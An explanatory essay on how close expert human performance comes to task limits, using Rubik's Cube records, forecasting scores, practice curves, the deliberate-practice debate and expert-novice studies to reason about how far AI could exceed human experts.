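# How close expert performance comes to the limits of human ability, and what that says about how far AI can exceed it

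## What does it mean for human ability to have a ceiling?

Human ability in a skill has a ceiling if there is a level that people cannot get past, however well they train. Psychologists look for such ceilings in practice curves, and sports scientists look in the history of records. Anyone estimating how far artificial intelligence (AI) could outdo human experts, meaning people with years of experience and recognised standing in a skill, also has to judge how much better than those experts it is possible to be. If a radiologist already makes almost every correct call that an X-ray image permits, a machine cannot do much better with the same image, but it could if she misses a third of what the image shows.

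Settling which of these describes a given skill is hard, partly because people use "the human limit" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "human limit"

A plateau is the level at which one person stops improving. Someone who has typed 60 words a minute for ten years is on a plateau. She may have stopped trying to get faster because that speed is enough for her job, rather than because her fingers or nerves limit her.

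The human record is the best performance anyone has produced so far on a stated measure, and it is usually easy to look up. It depends on how many people have tried, how hard they tried and which methods they knew. Someone may soon break it, so it doesn't establish the limit of human ability, though people often quote it as if it did.

The practical ceiling is the level of performance that people could not noticeably exceed, even with the best training and motivation, if they had no machine help during the task. They may train with a computer beforehand. The ceiling is at least as high as the human record, but how much higher can only be estimated, because nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

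The task optimum is the best result that any agent, human or not, could achieve given the information available in the task. Mathematicians have worked it out for some puzzles and small games, but for most kinds of work nobody knows what it is.

Headroom is the gap between the human record and the task optimum. People could close some of it, up to the practical ceiling, if more of them competed or trained better. Only machines, or people who use machines while they work, could go beyond that ceiling.

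### The Rubik's Cube, counted in moves

People compete to solve the Rubik's Cube both in the fewest moves and in the shortest time, so it shows how these meanings differ. The cube has about 43 quintillion (4.3 × 10¹⁹) positions. The web page *God's Number is 20* presents a proof, which took about 35 CPU-years of computing, that every position can be solved in at most 20 moves. ("God's number" is the number of moves a perfect solver would need for the hardest position.) A twist of one face by any amount counts as one move, a convention called the half-turn metric. Some positions do need all 20 moves. The first one proved to need them was the superflip, in which every piece is in its proper place but all twelve edge pieces are flipped. A typical random scramble needs only about 18, so 18 is roughly the task optimum for someone competing to use the fewest moves.

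In the fewest-moves event, competitors have an hour to find the shortest solution they can to a scramble, using cubes, pen and paper but no computer. The main ranking uses the mean of three attempts. The record, according to Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*, is 19.33 moves, from solutions of 18, 19 and 21 that Wong Chong Wen of Singapore found in March 2026. That is about 1.3 moves, or 7%, above a typical optimum of 18. The exact gap depends on his three scrambles, which may have had slightly shorter or longer optimal solutions than usual.

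The mathematical limit of 20 is the number of moves the worst positions need, so Wong's 19.33 did not beat it. His scrambles had optimal solutions at least as short as the ones he found.

A record overstates how well someone usually performs, because it is their best result. At an international fewest-moves competition in 2026, Wong and two others shared first place with a mean of 20.00 moves, according to the World Cube Association's *FMC World 2026* page. Two moves may therefore be a fairer figure than 1.3 for how far the best people usually are from perfect.

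Single attempts depend even more on luck. Sebastiano Tronto of Italy set the single-attempt record of 16 moves in 2019, and his other two solutions at the same event took 26 and 24 moves, according to Guinness World Records. Jacob Sherwen Brown later equalled the 16 at the UK championships. He had never got below 29 before, and his other two solutions that day took 31 and 33 moves, according to *Jacob Sherwen Brown ties Fewest Moves World Record single*, a post on a cube shop's blog. Scrambles with a solution as short as 16 are rare, so Brown was probably at the task optimum on that scramble, or very close to it. His own plateau was somewhere near 30, as far as one can tell from so few results.

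The practical ceiling for the mean of three should lie between the record of 19.33 and the optimum of about 18. We can estimate it this closely because the optimum is known and the record is already near it.

The condition about machine help matters here too. The same shop's post *Radomił Baran breaks fewest moves world record* describes a competitor who achieved a mean of 19.67 after downloading the scrambles more than a month ahead, which let him look for short solutions with online tools. Organisers have since banned him. That result would have been a record at the time, but it isn't evidence of what people can do unaided.

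Other conditions can change the human record much more. Cubing Contests, a website that lists unofficial results, includes a version of the event in which solvers may not backtrack and must keep their first solution, while a "smart" cube counts the turns. The best result is 33 moves and the best mean is 36, both from October 2025. Probably few people have worked seriously on this version, so those records may be easy to beat. Still, with the same cube and the same optimum of about 18 moves, the headroom is 18 moves instead of 1.3.

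### The Rubik's Cube against the clock

Human solving times for the Rubik's Cube are far from the optimum. Xuanyi Geng, a nine-year-old from China, solved the cube in 2.51 seconds on 6 October 2026, according to MixNews's *Девятилетний китаец установил новый рекорд скорости сборки кубика Рубика* (2026). Seven weeks later, a Mitsubishi Electric robot solved it about 31 times faster, in 0.081 seconds, the current machine record in Guinness World Records' *Fastest robot to solve a puzzle cube*.

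Part of the difference is that people use more moves than necessary. The scramble for the previous human record, Teodor Zajder's 2.76 seconds in February 2026, could be solved in as few as 16 moves, but Zajder used 20 on the first two stages alone, according to a reconstruction on the cubing site Ruwix. A person gets only a short look at the cube before the clock starts, too little to search for the shortest solution, so they combine sequences they have memorized.

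Hands account for much more of the difference. Zajder's solve took more than 20 turns in 2.76 seconds, or more than seven turns a second. The robot's motors can turn a face 90 degrees in 0.004 seconds (Xataka, *Un robot de Mitsubishi resuelve el cubo de Rubik en 0,081 segundos*), or 250 quarter turns a second.

Nobody knows the task optimum for time. The robot shows only that it is at most 0.081 seconds. The strength of the cube has begun to limit how fast machines can go. The Purdue University students who built the previous record robot, with a time of 0.103 seconds, had to reinforce the inside of their cube with 3D-printed nylon because turning at that speed could wreck it, according to Xataka. A tougher cube might allow a faster time.

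The practical ceiling for time is no clearer, and speedcubers have misjudged it before. According to Ruwix, they considered 3 seconds almost impossible for years. Then Zajder went under 3 seconds, also at the age of nine, and Geng took off another quarter of a second within eight months.

### Errors nobody can avoid, and tests that are too easy

A solver can see everything about the cube that matters, so a perfect solver would never waste a move. In many other tasks, the outcome depends partly on chance or on information nobody has, so even an ideal performer would make some errors. This remaining error is called irreducible error, and it keeps the task optimum below a perfect score.

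Probability forecasts show this most plainly. Researchers often grade them with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities forecast and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given for event i and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 60% to another that happens and 30% to one that does not. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, and their mean is about 0.087. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared differences for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every score, so two Brier scores are comparable only if both come from the same version.)

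Suppose each event in a long series has an 80% chance of happening, and nobody could know more than that. The ideal forecaster says 80% every time. Her squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it doesn't, so her average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. No agent can expect to do better. A person who scores 0.18 on these events is only 0.02 from the task optimum, though she looks mediocre compared with a score of zero. For real events, nobody knows the true chances, so people can disagree about how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible and how much is her own.

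A ceiling effect, by contrast, is a fault of measurement that occurs when a test is too easy or too coarse to separate strong performers. If the test is only whether someone can solve the cube within a minute, Geng, the robot and a hobbyist who takes 50 seconds all score 100%. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the hobbyist had reached the limit and that no machine could outdo her, but timing the solves would show that both conclusions were wrong.

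A ceiling effect makes people look closer to the task optimum than they are, while overlooking irreducible error makes them look further from it. A harder or finer test can remove a ceiling effect, but no test can remove irreducible error, because it depends on things nobody can know.

### How the scale changes the gap

Even when the human record and the optimum are both known, the gap between them can look large or small depending on the scale. For the Rubik's Cube, the optimum itself depends on how you count moves. The hardest position needs 20 moves if a half turn counts as one move, but *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* shows that the hardest position needs 26 if a half turn counts as two.

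How close human solvers have come to the robot's time depends heavily on whether the times are compared by difference or by ratio. The winner of the first Rubik's Cube world championship, in 1982, took 22.95 seconds. Human solvers have since cut that to 2.51, and the robot takes 0.081. People have therefore closed 89% of the original gap in seconds. But they have become 9 times faster and would have to become another 31 times faster to match the robot, which puts them only 39% of the way there on a logarithmic scale. Both calculations are correct. A machine can beat the current human time by no more than 2.51 seconds, because no time is shorter than zero, but the ratio between the two times could keep growing.

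Percentages of correct answers are easy to misread in the same way. A system that cuts its error rate from 2% to 1% makes half as many mistakes, but its accuracy rises only from 98% to 99%, which looks like almost nothing. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, this change raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). And if 1% of cases are beyond anyone's knowledge, a system with 99% accuracy has reached the task optimum.

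Game ratings bring in another scale. In chess and many other games, organisers compute an Elo rating for each player from the results of games, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, a player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

Between equals, the rating difference d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. Against someone 100 points stronger, 10^(100/400) is about 1.78, so the expected score is 1/2.78, or 0.36. At 400 points it is 1/11, about 0.09, and at 800 points it is 1/101, about 0.01. Over a hundred games, the first 400 Elo points of difference therefore lower the weaker player's expected total by about 41 game points, and the next 400 lower it by only 8 more. The Elo scale also has no value that represents perfect play. Ratings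 compare players with one another, so finding out how much room there is above the best chess or Go players takes other evidence.

The right scale depends on what is at stake. The number of errors matters in a hospital that tracks missed diagnoses, while the ratio between solving times matters in a factory that aims to solve as many cubes as possible per hour. A claim that experts are "close to the limit" means little without a measure and a scale.

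### From human headroom to AI

If experts are close to the best possible performance on a task, AI can exceed them only slightly. Otherwise, we can infer little from human performance about how good AI can get.

The cube gives an example of each. Ordinary software has long been able to find the shortest possible solutions. *Two-Phase-Algorithm and God's Algorithm* reports that in 2009 a program on a desktop computer found optimal solutions for 100,000 random positions. No future machine will find shorter ones, and the advantage over Wong's record is about 1.3 moves. But the program took about 12 seconds per cube on average, while Wong had an hour. A machine that is only slightly better than people on one measure can still be far ahead on speed or cost.

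In puzzle-cube solving time, robots quickly passed through the human range, the spread from beginners or typical people up to the human record. The robot record was one minute and four seconds in 2009 and fell below one second in 2016, as Senda recounts in *Japanese company's robot solves a puzzle cube in 0.305 seconds*. In those seven years, robots went from much slower than the 1982 champion to faster than any person has managed since, and they have become more than ten times faster again. The human record depends on the limits of human hands, which don't apply to motors.

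The Rubik's Cube is an unusually clear case because its rules are fixed and anyone can check the answer. For most skills, nobody has computed the optimum, so any claim that experts are near it or far below it has to rest on indirect evidence.

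## Do people stop improving with practice?

A flattening practice curve is the most familiar sign that someone has reached a limit. Over a person's first thousand attempts at a task, her times fall quickly at first and then hardly at all. She may have reached the best time that her nerves and muscles allow, or only the best that her method allows, or she may still be improving, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

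### The curve and its asymptote

For many tasks in which people try to get faster, the time per attempt roughly follows a formula that psychologists call a power law:

T(N) = A + B × N^(−c)

T(N) is the time the person takes on attempt number N. A is the asymptote, the time the curve approaches but never reaches. B is the excess over A on the first attempt, and the exponent c sets how quickly the excess shrinks. Halving the excess takes 2^(1/c) times as many attempts, or 32 times as many if c is 0.2. At that rate, a person who has made 1,000 attempts would need a total of 32,000 to halve the excess that remains.

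Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, gathered practice data from tasks as different as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, reading upside-down text and playing a solitaire card game. A power law described improvement well in nearly all of the tasks. They suggested that people learn to handle larger and larger patterns as single units. Large patterns turn up less often than small ones, so each new one helps less than the last.

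Fitting such a curve gives a value for A, but the data usually determine it only weakly, which makes it an unreliable estimate of the person's limit. Suppose one person's times follow a curve with A = 1 second, B = 10 and c = 0.2, and another's follow one with A = 2 seconds, B = 9.1 and c = 0.24.

| Attempt | Time if A = 1 second | Time if A = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
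| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Over the first 100 attempts, the curves are never more than a tenth of a second apart. Most people's times vary by more than that from one attempt to the next, so a researcher who stopped at attempt 100 couldn't tell which curve a person was on. Yet the second curve's asymptote, A, is twice the first's. Its slightly larger c offsets the higher A, and the difference only shows after thousands of attempts.

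Slow improvement is easy to mistake for no improvement. At attempt 10,000 on the first curve, another hundred attempts save about three thousandths of a second. The person would reasonably conclude that she had stopped improving, though her time of 2.6 seconds is still more than double her asymptote.

### Cigar makers and the speed of a machine

Only data that extend far into the flat part of a learning curve can determine its asymptote. *A Theory of the Acquisition of Speed-Skill* (Crossman, 1959) has such data for operators of cigar-making machines, from newcomers to people who had made millions of cigars over many years. The time per cigar kept falling over years of work, then flattened near the machine's cycle time, the shortest time in which it could make a cigar.

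These operators had nearly reached the task optimum for that job on that machine. The data don't show how fast their hands could have moved on a quicker machine. An automatic operator would have been barely faster on the same machine, though the factory could have gained a great deal of speed by replacing the machine.

Another weakness in Crossman's evidence about learning is that he compared different people instead of following the same people for years. If slow workers tended to quit, the experienced group would be faster partly because the slow workers had left.

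### From 7 digits to 79

The limit in the cigar factory came from the equipment. A well-known memory experiment shows that training can greatly raise a limit that seems mental. Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a college student who could repeat 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

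Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) reported the experiment in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*. The experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and the student tried to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed. He practised in sessions of about an hour, spread over more than a year.

At first he rehearsed the digits under his breath and did no better than most people. He was a runner, and he then began to code the digits as running times. He would hear 3, 4, 9, 2 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile at the time. That gave him one thing to remember instead of four, and his span started to climb. When a group made no sense as a running time, he turned it into a date or an age, so that 893 became 89.3 years old, a very old man. With these codes, he could encode almost any group of three or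 four digits.

Coding alone could increase his span only to a point, because he still had to remember the groups in order. Someone who can keep four groups of four digits in order has a span of 16. The student exceeded this limit by arranging the groups into larger groups, such as several four-digit groups followed by several three-digit ones, and later by grouping those larger groups too. To recall the list, he worked down through this structure, so he always knew which group came next.

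After some months of training, the experimenters gave him consonants instead of digits, and his span was about six. His codes, which were based on running times, ages and dates, didn't work for consonants. When they gave him digits chosen not to fit the codes, his span fell almost to where it had started. The training had therefore taught him methods for remembering one kind of material, but left his short-term memory about as small as before.

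An estimate of how many digits people can recall would have been far too low if it were based on untrained people or on this student's first few sessions. Even 79 digits was not the limit, since competitors in memory sports have recalled several times as many.

### Plateaus that belong to a method

Gray and Lindstedt (2017) explain this kind of progress in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*. A person who practises with one method improves along a curve that flattens towards that method's limit. If she tries a new method, she usually gets worse for a while because she hasn't practised it. If the new method is better, her performance then leaps above the old curve and starts to flatten towards a new limit.

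For example, a typist who uses two fingers may reach 40 words a minute after years of practice and get no faster. If she learns to type with all ten fingers, she will be slower for some weeks, then probably a good deal faster than before. In the formula, the change of method gives her a new A.

Researchers often miss sudden dips and leaps in performance because they average over many learners. People change methods at different times, so one person's dip cancels another's leap and the average looks smooth. Even if an asymptote fits the group curve well, the curve may not describe any individual in the group. Gray and Lindstedt therefore examine individual records and use statistical tests to find abrupt changes in each person's performance.

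Their account makes it hard to infer a practical ceiling from a plateau, however long it has lasted, but it doesn't imply that every plateau will end. A person can leap only if a better method exists and she finds it or learns it from a teacher or, more recently, a machine. If a plateau never ends, there may have been no better method, or nobody may have found it. The cigar makers' plateau is unusual because its cause, the cigar-making machine, was visible.

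### The violinists and the case for practice

People with access to the same methods still plateau at very different levels of skill. If the difference comes mostly from how much they have practised, someone could beat the human record just by training more, and the practical limit would depend on how many useful hours of practice fit into a life. Otherwise, extra practice would raise the record only slightly.

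Ericsson, who had helped to train the digit student, looked for equally large gains outside the laboratory. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Teachers had chosen the "best" group as possible international soloists and placed the "good" group a step below them. The third group came from a department with lower admission standards, and most of its students were likely to become music teachers. All the students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since starting the violin.

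*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) reports that by age 18, the best group had accumulated an average of 7,410 hours of practice, the good group 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. Ericsson and his co-authors concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in eventual performance. They saw no important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports. By practice they meant "deliberate practice", or activities designed to improve performance, as opposed to playing for fun or performing for money.

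The best violinists had practiced for more than 10,000 hours on average by age 20, and Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) turned this into a rule that 10,000 hours make an expert. Ericsson rejected the rule. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), he and Harwell call the number far from magical and estimate that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

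### How much of the difference practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald tested the claim in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 88 earlier studies with 11,135 participants in total. Each study related people's accumulated practice to their performance.

They reported the share of variance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two. If practice explains 25% of the variance, someone who predicts each person's performance from hours of practice makes squared errors that are on average 25% smaller than if he had guessed the group average for everybody. At 100%, hours would predict performance perfectly. The researchers later corrected their results in a *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018), and Hambrick and colleagues give the corrected figures:

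| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions rests on only seven results from 321 people, so it is weak evidence that practice doesn't matter at work. Predictability made a clearer difference. In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

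Chess players differ widely in how much they practice before reaching master level. Hambrick and colleagues discuss a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which players reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before becoming masters, including practice in groups. For solitary study alone, Ericsson and Harwell give a range of 1,612 to 14,196 hours. On either count, the slowest player took about eight or nine times as many hours as the fastest. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had spent years playing socially, with little serious study.

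Practice can still be important for each person. As Hambrick and colleagues point out, everyone in a group could improve enormously with training even if the people who trained most were no better than the rest. The digit student improved more than tenfold through training, but that doesn't tell us whether another student with the same training would have reached 30 digits or 150.

### The violin study again

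Macnamara and Maitra repeated the Berlin study in Cleveland with 39 violin students in three groups of 13. In Berlin, the interviewers had told students the purpose of the study, and nothing in the published account indicates that the interviewers were unaware of each student's group. An interviewer who expects the best students to have practised most can unintentionally lead those students to give higher estimates of their practice. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know which group a student was in, and the students did not know that there were groups.

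The best violinists estimated that they had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours by age 18, compared with 9,844 hours for the good violinists and 4,558 for the less accomplished ones. The difference between the best and good groups was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the best violinists had practised less than the good group's average, and their individual totals ranged from 3,978 to 14,664 hours.

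Membership in the three groups accounted for 26% of the variance in practice, compared with 48% in Berlin, although the Berlin figure comes from a comparison that merged the upper two groups. Both samples are small. The Cleveland students had also entered far more competitions than the Berlin students, so they may have been more accomplished overall. Macnamara and Maitra suggest that hours might matter less at that level. In Cleveland, practice still distinguished the upper two groups from the lowest, but not from each other.

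### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson's main reply was that his critics had counted other activities as deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell reserve that term for individual training in which a qualified teacher sets a goal and an exercise for reaching it, and the student gets immediate feedback and tries again. They call it purposeful practice when people design such exercises for themselves, structured practice when a coach leads a group session, and naive practice when people simply play the game or do the job. They object that the 2014 analysis mixed all four together, and even counted hours that nurses in training spent in lectures.

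Having removed every result that did not measure deliberate or purposeful practice and tie it to reproducible performance, they were left with 14 of the original 157. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance. They then corrected for unreliable measurement. People remember their past practice imperfectly, and a single test or tournament captures skill imperfectly, and random errors of both kinds make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction divides the variance explained by the reliability of each measure, where 1 would mean no random error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance. The correlation they had found was 0.54, and its square, 0.2916, is the 29% before rounding:

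0.2916 / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

On this estimate, practice explains 61% of the variance, which would justify saying it "largely" accounts for differences in skill. But the result depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.6. In an earlier analysis of chess and music, Hambrick and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.8 for practice. With that value, the corrected figure is less than half, about 46%. *Toward a multifactorial model of expertise* (Hambrick, 2018) cites a corrected estimate of 37% for music alone.

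The correction also assumes that people's memory errors are random. If successful people tend to remember more practice than they did, the raw correlation is already too high, and the correction raises it further. Data from Macnamara and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers logged the practice as it happened. The logged studies may have differed in other ways, so biased memory is not the only possible explanation.

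Hambrick and colleagues accuse Ericsson of changing his criteria for what counts as deliberate practice. In an earlier commentary, he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the meta-analysis, including several of his own that he had previously used as evidence for deliberate practice. They also quote him saying sometimes that a teacher must design the practice and sometimes that performers can design it themselves. The original violin study had measured solitary practice, regardless of who designed it.

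So far, there is little evidence that the teacher is what matters. In Ericsson and Harwell's own reanalysis, the correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice under a teacher and 0.51 for practice without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Macnamara and Maitra asked their violinists about both kinds of practice and found that hours of teacher-designed practice predicted their level no better than hours of practice alone.

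The two sides disagree less about innate differences than their dispute suggests. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, points out that the 1993 paper accepted that people may inherit differences in how willing they are to keep practising. Such differences could affect the level a person finally reaches, even if hours of good practice were the only direct cause of skill.

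Ericsson had better evidence for his argument that total hours are a poor measure of useful practice. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study of expert pianists in which the older ones had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and the young ones, who were at the start of their careers, for 17,927, yet the older pianists played no better. Ericsson and Harwell explain that much of the older pianists' practice after music school served to maintain what they could already do. Ageing may also have cancelled some of the gains.

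### Among the very best

If practice determined where people level off, it should still distinguish the good from the best. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) found that practice explained only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes. Ericsson and Harwell reply that this is expected when everyone in the group is very good. When performance varies little, anything that helped people get into the group will look less important within it. They are right about the statistics, but the 1993 paper had claimed that practice is closely related to differences even among elite performers.

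*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It reviews 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. Hambrick and Macnamara co-wrote it, so it is not independent of the earlier criticism.

The top young performers and the top adult performers are mostly different people. In chess, the world's top ten players under the age of 14 and the later adult top ten are nearly 90% different people. Athletes who reach international junior championships are still about 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach senior ones, but they are so few that more than 70% of senior international athletes never reached a junior championship at that level.

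Among top performers, those who become the very best tend to have performed worse when young. Chess players who reached the world's top three were on average 48 Elo points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points weaker at age 14. This comparison includes only 24 players. In sport, where the samples are much larger, world-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less, and on average they had also spent nine years of their youth doing two other sports.

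Güllich and colleagues respond to the objection about narrow groups by arguing that it could explain a weak relation between early and later performance, but not a reversed one. That is true if people are selected only for adult performance, but selection along the way could still reverse the relation. Suppose coaches keep every child who is winning, but keep a slow starter only if she shows unusual promise in some other respect. The remaining slow starters will then be exceptionally promising, and may well overtake the early winners, even though starting slowly did not help them.

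The finding that the best had practised less in their main discipline therefore does not prove that practising less would make anyone better. Many of them had still practised a great deal. The review suggests that trying several disciplines helps people find the one that suits them, teaches them to learn in more than one way, and lowers the risk of injury and burnout, but these are still hypotheses.

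Whatever the cause, early progress is a poor guide to the level someone will eventually reach, much as the first hundred attempts were in the two practice curves. Yet many sports academies and music schools choose children by early performance. If they turn away some who would have become the best, today's records come from a smaller pool of talent than they could, and the practical ceiling is further above those records.

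## How much better are experts than well-trained novices?

Practice curves and early results are little help in finding a person's limit. Another approach is to compare experts who have decades of experience in a job with novices who have had only short, targeted training in it. If the experts are barely better, that might seem to show that there is little left to gain, and that AI could not do much better either.

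Researchers have found small gaps of this kind in several professions, but on some of the same tasks, a simple formula clearly outperformed most of the experts.

### One minute of instruction

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them within hours of hatching, about a month before the comb and other visible signs of sex appear. A professional chick sexer opens the chick's rear vent with finger pressure, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and drops the chick into one of two trays. The job had a reputation for taking years to learn.

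Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years and asked him to circle the important part in a set of photographs. He circled a bump, which they noticed bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They explained this on a sheet with a few sketches, which took about a minute to read.

They then showed 18 of these photographs, half of them showing males, to 36 students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chick sexing. Those at one university read the sheet between two attempts and improved from 60.5% correct to 84%. Those at the other had two attempts without the sheet and went from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who had done the job for 24 years on average, got 72%.

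After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The novices had apparently learned much of what the professionals were looking for.

The photographs, however, tested only part of the job. The professionals estimated that at their best they had sorted live chicks with 99.4% accuracy, at about 960 birds an hour. Their estimates are credible because hatcheries paid them for each correctly sorted bird and kept careful records. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting each picture by how common its type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. A professional who is unsure about a live chick can also press and release the bump until its shape becomes clear. Biederman and Shiffrar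 thought it highly unlikely that their novices could have matched the professionals on the job.

The professionals had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best, partly because some types of chick are so rare. The last few percentage points could make a large difference to a sexer's pay. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer there would have lost $8.00 on every thousand chicks at 95% accuracy and earned $7.84 at 99.4%.

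At their best, professional chick sexers are 99.4% accurate on live birds, so a machine could be at most 0.6 percentage points more accurate, though it might be much faster. Someone who saw only their lower scores on photographs might overestimate how many avoidable errors they make.

### Clinicians, doctors and political experts

Another well-known comparison, *The Effectiveness of Clinicians' Judgments* (Goldberg, 1959), included novices with no training at all. It used a test in which psychologists look for signs of brain damage in patients' copies of geometric figures. Four clinical psychologists, ten trainees and eight secretaries judged the drawings of 30 patients, half of whom had brain damage. The psychologists classified 65% of the patients correctly, the trainees 70% and the secretaries 67%.

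The judges saw only the drawings, whereas a psychologist at work can also talk to the patient and read the file. So this doesn't show that the secretaries could have done the psychologists' job. Goldberg also gave the drawings to a leading authority on the test, who worked more slowly than the others and got 83% right. Someone with a true success rate of 67% would do that well on 30 cases only about 4% of the time, so the authority had probably seen something in the drawings that the other psychologists missed.

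*The Process-Performance Paradox in Expert Judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) reviewed research on predicting complicated outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or an applicant will do well at university. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), the review found that training improves such predictions but further professional experience often does not. The paradox in the title is that experts know much more than novices and think about cases differently, yet often predict little better.

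Experience is sometimes associated with worse performance among doctors. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. Older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome in 32 evaluations and on some outcomes in another 13. They did better on every outcome in only one.

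All these doctors had completed medical training, so the review doesn't compare doctors with novices. Many of the evaluations tested whether doctors knew or followed current recommendations, which recent graduates had just learned. An older doctor may be behind on guidelines but better at recognising an unusual illness, and few of the evaluations would have detected this skill.

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) collected about 28,000 forecasts over almost 20 years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to Collins's notes on the book, an expert typically answered a question by dividing ten points among three outcomes, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. Specialists were no more accurate about their own subject than well-informed people from outside it. Most of these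 outsiders were specialists in other subjects, not novices. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than both groups. This suggests that education and following the news helped, but specialising in the subject did not.

### Where years of practice pay

Nobody gets near expert level in chess after a month's instruction. Someone who has just learned to play may be 1,500 Elo points below a grandmaster, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts they would score about one point in 5,600 games.

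Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master had no advantage. He had learned to recognise one kind of material, like the student who coded digits as running times. From this work, researchers estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, too many to teach in a short course.

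The gap between experts and novices is just as clear in music. Even the least accomplished group of Cleveland violin students had practised for thousands of hours on average, and a beginner after an hour's lesson could not have played their pieces at all.

Experience makes a difference even among qualified surgeons. In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control After Radical Prostatectomy*, Vickers and colleagues (2007) studied 7,765 patients of 72 surgeons and adjusted for how advanced each cancer was. They estimated that the cancer would return within five years in 17.9% of patients whose surgeon had done the operation 10 times before, and 10.7% of those whose surgeon had done it 250 times. They counted previous operations of the same kind, whereas Choudhry and colleagues counted years of experience, which may include little practice at the skill tested.

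Shanteau's *Competence in Experts* (1992) sorted occupations by whether research had found real expertise in them. In his lists, as reported in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks but not others. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting fraud.

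Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They agreed on two conditions for real expertise. The situation must contain observable signs with a stable relation to what will happen, and people must have a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Chess players have both predictable patterns to learn and timely feedback on their decisions. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have enough of both that some could recognise infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers lack predictable patterns, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Psychotherapists often learn late, if ever, whether their long-term predictions came true.

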